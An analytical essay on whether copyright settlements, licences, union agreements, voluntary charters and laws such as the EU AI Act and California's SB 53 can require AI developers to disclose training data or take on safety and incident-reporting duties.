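The Google Books settlement would have protected authors' personal information better than readers'. Google would have had to keep confidential any personal details it received from copyright owners under the deal. But the campaign group Consumer Watchdog told the court that Google could record which books a person read, how long they spent on each and which pages they looked at.

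Google said it had committed to certain safeguards for readers, but Chin noted that these were "voluntary undertakings only". He thought the parties could have added more protection and still left room for Google's marketing.

If the settlement had gone ahead and Google had started to target advertising at people who read books about cancer, those readers would have had no right under the settlement to stop it. Authors could have complained, but they were due most of the advertising revenue, so better-targeted advertising might have raised their income. The readers needed a privacy law, or a negotiator who would not profit from the advertising.

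### Destroying the files but keeping the models

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California counted Anthropic's duty to destroy its pirated books among the "forward-looking protections" in the authors' settlement. Anthropic's assurance that it had not trained its commercial models on those files is also a small disclosure. But a novelist still does not know whether the company bought a printed copy of her book, scanned it and trained on it, or which other books it used.

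The court refused objectors' requests for source attribution, the deletion of models and an end to training on scanned books. Anthropic gave an assurance that it had not used the pirated files in its commercial models. If that is accurate, deleting those models would have been an odd remedy for the piracy.

The court kept the power to enforce the settlement at any party's request. If evidence emerged that Anthropic had kept the files, the class lawyers could return to the same court without starting a new case. Such evidence would be hard to find, because an author cannot search Anthropic's servers.

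### The agreement on song lyrics

A lawsuit over song lyrics produced a more detailed set of duties. Universal, Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023, alleging that it had trained Claude on their lyrics and that Claude reproduced them. They asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while a case continues. They wanted Anthropic to stop training new models on their lyrics and to keep the filters it already used to block infringing output.

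The two sides reached agreement on the filters, and Judge Eumi Lee turned it into a court order on 2 January 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025) sets out these terms:

- Anthropic must keep its existing safeguards and apply similar ones to new models and products.
- It may change the safeguards as long as they do not become materially less effective.
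- The publishers can report a failure in writing at any time during the lawsuit, and Anthropic must respond quickly and investigate.
- Anthropic must then explain in detail when and how it will deal with the problem, or say clearly that it will not.
- The publishers can ask the court for a fast decision, and the court can enforce the agreement.

For example, a new version of Claude might print two verses of a Universal song when someone asks for words to sing at a wedding. Universal's lawyers would send Anthropic the request and the answer. Anthropic might find that its filter misses requests worded this way and promise to fix it within a week. If Anthropic refused, Universal could take the written refusal to Lee.

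These duties are fairly easy to check, because a publisher can type a request into Claude and see what comes back. They may also help people outside the case, such as songwriters with other publishers, because Anthropic described its safeguards as covering copyrighted content in general. But those songwriters cannot use the complaints procedure or ask the judge to enforce the order.

The agreement sets no maximum failure rate, so the parties could dispute whether a change has made the filters materially weaker. Quinn Emanuel's *Client Alert* (2025) notes that the publishers had said the safeguards "appear far from perfect". The complaints procedure also lasts only as long as the lawsuit.

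The dispute about training continued. In March 2025, Lee refused to stop Anthropic from training on the lyrics during the case. A year later, the publishers asked her to rule that Anthropic had infringed the lyrics of 499 songs, both in training Claude and in Claude's output, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic answered that the training was fair use and that users cause any lyrics to appear in the output, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026).

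At a hearing in late October 2026, the judge called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and said she could not get clear answers about the types of output at issue (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). In early November, a California judge dismissed the publishers' separate claims over more than 20,000 songs but let them revise their complaint (Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

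Anthropic's argument that users are responsible for infringing output could affect future safeguards as well as damages. If courts accepted it, publishers would have a weaker claim to give up in return for a filter, and developers would have less reason to agree to one.

### How record companies changed Udio and Suno

Record companies have used settlements to change how AI products work. Universal Music settled its lawsuit against the song generator Udio in October 2025 and agreed to license music for a new service, planned for 2026. Users would make and play songs inside a "walled garden" and could not take them elsewhere. Udio immediately stopped downloads from its existing service. After subscribers complained, it gave them 48 hours to save the songs they had already made.

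Warner Music's settlement with Suno, another song generator, followed in November 2025 and was less strict. Suno said free users would be able to play and share songs but not download them, and most paying users would have a monthly download limit. It also said it would retire its existing models after launching licensed ones in 2026. Warner's artists could choose whether to let users generate songs with their voices. Universal and Sony did not join this settlement.

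The download limits mainly protect the record companies' sales, because songs kept on Udio cannot compete with Universal's artists on Spotify. The limits are a commercial choice. STIM's Swedish licence, by contrast, lets users put generated songs on streaming services.

Still, the deals show how much a private bargain can change. Udio altered its product within days, and Suno agreed to replace its models. Some authors in the Anthropic case asked for something similar to Suno's concession but didn't get it. The record companies had more bargaining power than the authors because they held rights to music that Udio and Suno wanted to use in future products.

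Udio's users had subscribed to a service with downloads, and nobody represented them when the companies agreed to remove that feature. Any stronger limit on an AI product could create the same problem, even one that most people would support on safety grounds.

### Disclosure to Hollywood writers

The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, won a different kind of disclosure after a 148-day strike in 2023. Under its agreement with the Hollywood studios, a company must tell a writer if AI generated any of the material it gives her to work on. The company cannot require her to use AI writing software or use AI-generated text as a reason to reduce her writing credit. The studios also agreed to meet the guild at least twice a year, at its request, to discuss their use of AI.

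A writer has a financial reason to care about this duty. If a studio gave her a chatbot's outline and said a person had written it, she might accept the lower fee for a rewrite or share the credit with someone who had contributed nothing. She can complain to the guild, which can take the case to arbitration, and she does not need to prove what any model was trained on.

The agreement left open whether studios could train AI on writers' scripts, and the guild reserved the right to argue that they could not. The agreement also ran only until 1 May 2026, so the guild had to negotiate over AI again. Writers who can strike together are in a better position to negotiate than a novelist whose publisher licenses her book without consulting her.

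### Clearview and the limits on who could use it

The best example of a private lawsuit restricting an entire AI system comes from privacy law. Clearview AI built a facial recognition tool with billions of photographs collected from the internet. Customers could upload a picture of a stranger and search for others of the same person. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several community groups sued the company in Illinois in 2020. Some of the groups worked with survivors of domestic violence and undocumented immigrants, who had particular reason to fear such searches.

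A settlement that a state court approved in May 2022 bars Clearview from giving most private businesses and individuals in the United States access to its database. Clearview also agreed not to sell access to government bodies in Illinois, including the police, for five years. Federal agencies and police forces in other states could remain customers.

The ACLU could demand these limits because Illinois law lets people sue companies for taking biometric data, such as the geometry of a face, without consent. The statute addressed the harm the groups feared, so restricting the database was a natural way to settle their claim. A copyright suit by a photographer whose pictures were in the database would have been a much weaker basis for deciding which police forces could search it.

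The groups' preference for restrictions over money also mattered. In a separate class action over Clearview's database, a federal judge approved a settlement in March 2025 that gave class members a claim on 23% of the company's value. Class members, including any who dislike facial recognition, will therefore earn more if Clearview does well. Attorneys general from many states had objected to the settlement, partly because it lacked meaningful limits on Clearview's conduct.

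Even the 2022 settlement is only a partial model for AI safety. It controls who can use the database, but it does not require Clearview to report mistaken matches that lead to arrests.

### What creators' groups asked for in October 2026

On 14 October 2026 the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, launched a charter on AI with writers' organisations from the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Its supporters included the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro, according to *Creative industries launch Ethical AI Charter* (Davis, 2026).

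The Society of Authors' *Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries* is for organisations that use AI, such as publishers, literary agencies and prize bodies. Signatories promise to get a creator's consent before training a model on their work, assess the risks of each use of AI, publish a policy on where they use it, and say when it has produced a material part of a published work. The society's chair said she would encourage all her own publishers to sign (Albanese, 2026, *Authors, Industry Groups Announce Global ‘Charter’*).

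The charter puts pressure on developers through their customers. Signatories agree to favour AI services from developers that license their training data and are open about it, "where viable alternatives exist". The pledge draws on a framework called CLEAR, which begins with consent and licensing. ACEVO's *Five steps leaders can take to implement AI responsibly in your workplace* (2026) explains that consent in this framework means buying software trained on work that was lawfully obtained and used with its creators' permission.

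A publisher that spends £200,000 a year on AI tools has little influence over a large developer, but hundreds of publishers and agencies together could create a useful market for licensed models. The weakness is that each signatory decides for itself whether an alternative is viable, and the charter sets no penalty for getting this wrong.

In their launch statement, the organisers also referred to existential threats from AI, and the society's chief executive, Anna Ganley, called on the British government to regulate. But she accepted that the charter would not solve the larger threats to society, and its pledges do not cover model testing or accident reporting by AI developers. Creators' groups may care about these risks and still reasonably leave them to governments, since authors have no special knowledge of how to test a model.

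The Society of Authors withdrew from its own charter a week after the launch. According to Davis (2026), in *Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries*, it wanted time to listen to members and planned to discuss the next steps at its annual meeting on 19 November. The Bookseller's *Society of Authors withdraws from Ethical AI Charter after member backlash* attributes the decision to members' objections. In its *AI Charter feedback form*, the society asked whether such a charter had any value in principle, and gave removing "ethical" from the title as an example of a possible change.

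The withdrawal shows how little a voluntary code guarantees. The society could leave after seven days without legal consequences, and so could a publisher that found the consent rule expensive. A licence containing the same rule would at least let the other party sue for breach of contract.

### The European Union's public summary

European law gives everyone some information about training data, whether or not they have signed a deal. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the duty with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

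Under the Commission's template, companies name the main public datasets and give information about licensed, scraped, user and synthetic data. A large company must list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content it scraped from them. It must also describe how it respected owners' opt-outs.

A poet in Lisbon can read the summary without hiring a lawyer or proving that the developer used her work. Paying a publisher does not release the developer from the duty, because the publisher cannot waive it.

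The summary is much less detailed than a contract could be, though. If a developer took text from 50,000 domains, it would list 5,000 of them, probably not including an illustrator's small website. The template does not require a list of individual books. A large publisher could negotiate for a full list of its titles that the developer had used, perhaps on condition that the publisher kept it confidential. Its authors would benefit only if the contract allowed the publisher to share the list with them.

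Contracts could therefore plausibly require disclosure, in addition to public rules. Rightsholders want to know about copying of their work, partly because the information helps them negotiate a price, but they have less interest in system safety.

### Why a publisher might sell a safety promise

In an invented example, a newspaper group negotiating a $10 million licence with an AI developer asks it to let outside experts test every new model. The developer offers an extra $500,000 if the group drops the request. The tests would prevent $20 million of expected harm to the public, but only $50,000 of that harm would fall on the group. The group therefore gains $450,000 by giving up the tests, while the rest of the public bears $19.95 million of expected harm that the tests would have prevented.

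Most copyright owners would be in a similar position. A novelist would notice if a model copied her chapter, but an accident at a power station has no particular connection with her book. Even if she cared about such accidents, her publisher might negotiate the licence.

The parties could reduce this problem by giving an outside body the right to enforce the safety terms. American courts generally let outsiders enforce a contract only if the parties meant to give them that right, so the parties should name the body in the contract and list its powers. They should also agree not to remove the terms without the body's consent. This would stop the newspaper group from selling the promise later, but the group would still need a reason to ask for it at the start.

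Negotiators with different priorities might supply that reason. The ACLU wanted to restrict Clearview, and the Writers Guild wanted rules about AI at work. A journalists' union could insist that its employer include safety terms in any licence. But the union would probably have to use bargaining power that could otherwise go toward pay, so its members would need to care a great deal about those terms.

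Breaches of these duties would also be hard to detect. A music publisher can test a lyric filter from any computer, but it cannot see whether a developer skipped a safety test or kept quiet about an accident. Audit rights in the licence would help. They could give a safety auditor access to the developer's records, much as the CLA can audit its customers. Auditing an AI model takes rarer skills than checking photocopies, so it would make sense for many rightsholders to share one auditor.

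It would also help if the parties published their safety terms, because journalists and former employees would then know what the developer had promised and could recognise a breach. A developer may have good commercial reasons to hide its prices, but those reasons are much weaker for a clause about accidents. SPUR's standard for reporting the use of news articles relies on a similar idea, since a common format makes missing information easier to spot.

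Class settlements must also stay close to the lawsuit. In the Google Books opinion, Chin applied a U.S. Supreme Court test for consent decrees. A decree must resolve a dispute that the court has power to hear, fall within the general scope of the complaint and further the aims of the law on which the complaint is based. The test comes from a race discrimination case, where the decree could govern future conduct because it remedied past discrimination.

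By the same reasoning, a settlement about copied lyrics can include a filter that blocks lyrics, and a settlement about pirated books can require destroying the files. A duty to check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon would probably fail the test in a copyright case, because copyright law does not aim to prevent such weapons.

A direct deal can include almost any lawful duty, but no court supervises it unless a party sues. Clearview's opponents avoided this trade-off by suing under a law that covered the harm they wanted to prevent.

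### An illustration: who would enforce an incident report?

The clause below is an invented example for a licence between an AI developer and a publisher. The Reviewer is an independent safety organisation that both parties have agreed to name.

> The Developer will send a written report to the Publisher and the Reviewer within three days of learning that one of its models has contributed to a death, a serious injury or more than $1 million of damage, or has escaped the Developer's control. The Reviewer may inspect the Developer's incident records twice a year and will publish a summary of each report. The Developer will pay $20,000 for each day a report is late. The Publisher or the Reviewer may enforce this clause in court. The parties may change or waive it only with the Reviewer's published consent.

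The Reviewer makes most of the difference, as a comparison with an ordinary two-party clause shows.

| Question | Ordinary clause | Clause with the Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the report? | The developer that signed | The developer that signed |
| Who can check? | The publisher, mostly from news stories and leaks | An expert with access to the records |
| Who can enforce it? | The publisher | The publisher or the Reviewer |
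| What does a breach cost? | Probably very little | $20,000 a day, if a court upholds the sum |
| Who can waive it? | The publisher, perhaps for money | The publisher, if the Reviewer agrees |

The inspections are essential because the developer has to report on itself. Under the lyrics agreement, a publisher that finds a failure sends the evidence to Anthropic. But a publisher is unlikely to discover an accident inside a developer's systems, and a developer tempted to hide one would also be tempted to break the reporting clause.

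A court might not enforce the daily payment. American courts usually reject an agreed sum that punishes a party instead of estimating the other side's loss. A report 30 days late would cost $600,000, even though the publisher may have lost nothing. The parties could argue that the money covers the Reviewer's extra work, but that would probably justify a smaller sum.

The publisher could instead have the right to suspend the licence. Suspension would matter to a developer whose assistant needs the day's news, but much less to one that had already finished training on an archive. The publisher would also lose its fee, so it might overlook a late report. The Reviewer would be hard to trust with this power too, because it would be risking the publisher's income, not its own.

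The reporting duty would also not apply to a developer that relies on fair use and signs no licences, even if its models were the most dangerous on the market. If the clause were expensive to comply with, it might even encourage developers to avoid licensing.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from the largest developers. Unlike a term in a payment deal, this duty applies whether or not a developer has licensed any books, and no publisher can waive it.

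The California law keeps individual incident reports out of the public records, so a private clause could still add transparency. A publisher could ask the developer to give the Reviewer a copy of any incident report it already has to file, with sensitive security details removed, and let the Reviewer publish a summary. The developer would have little extra work but would have to accept the publicity.
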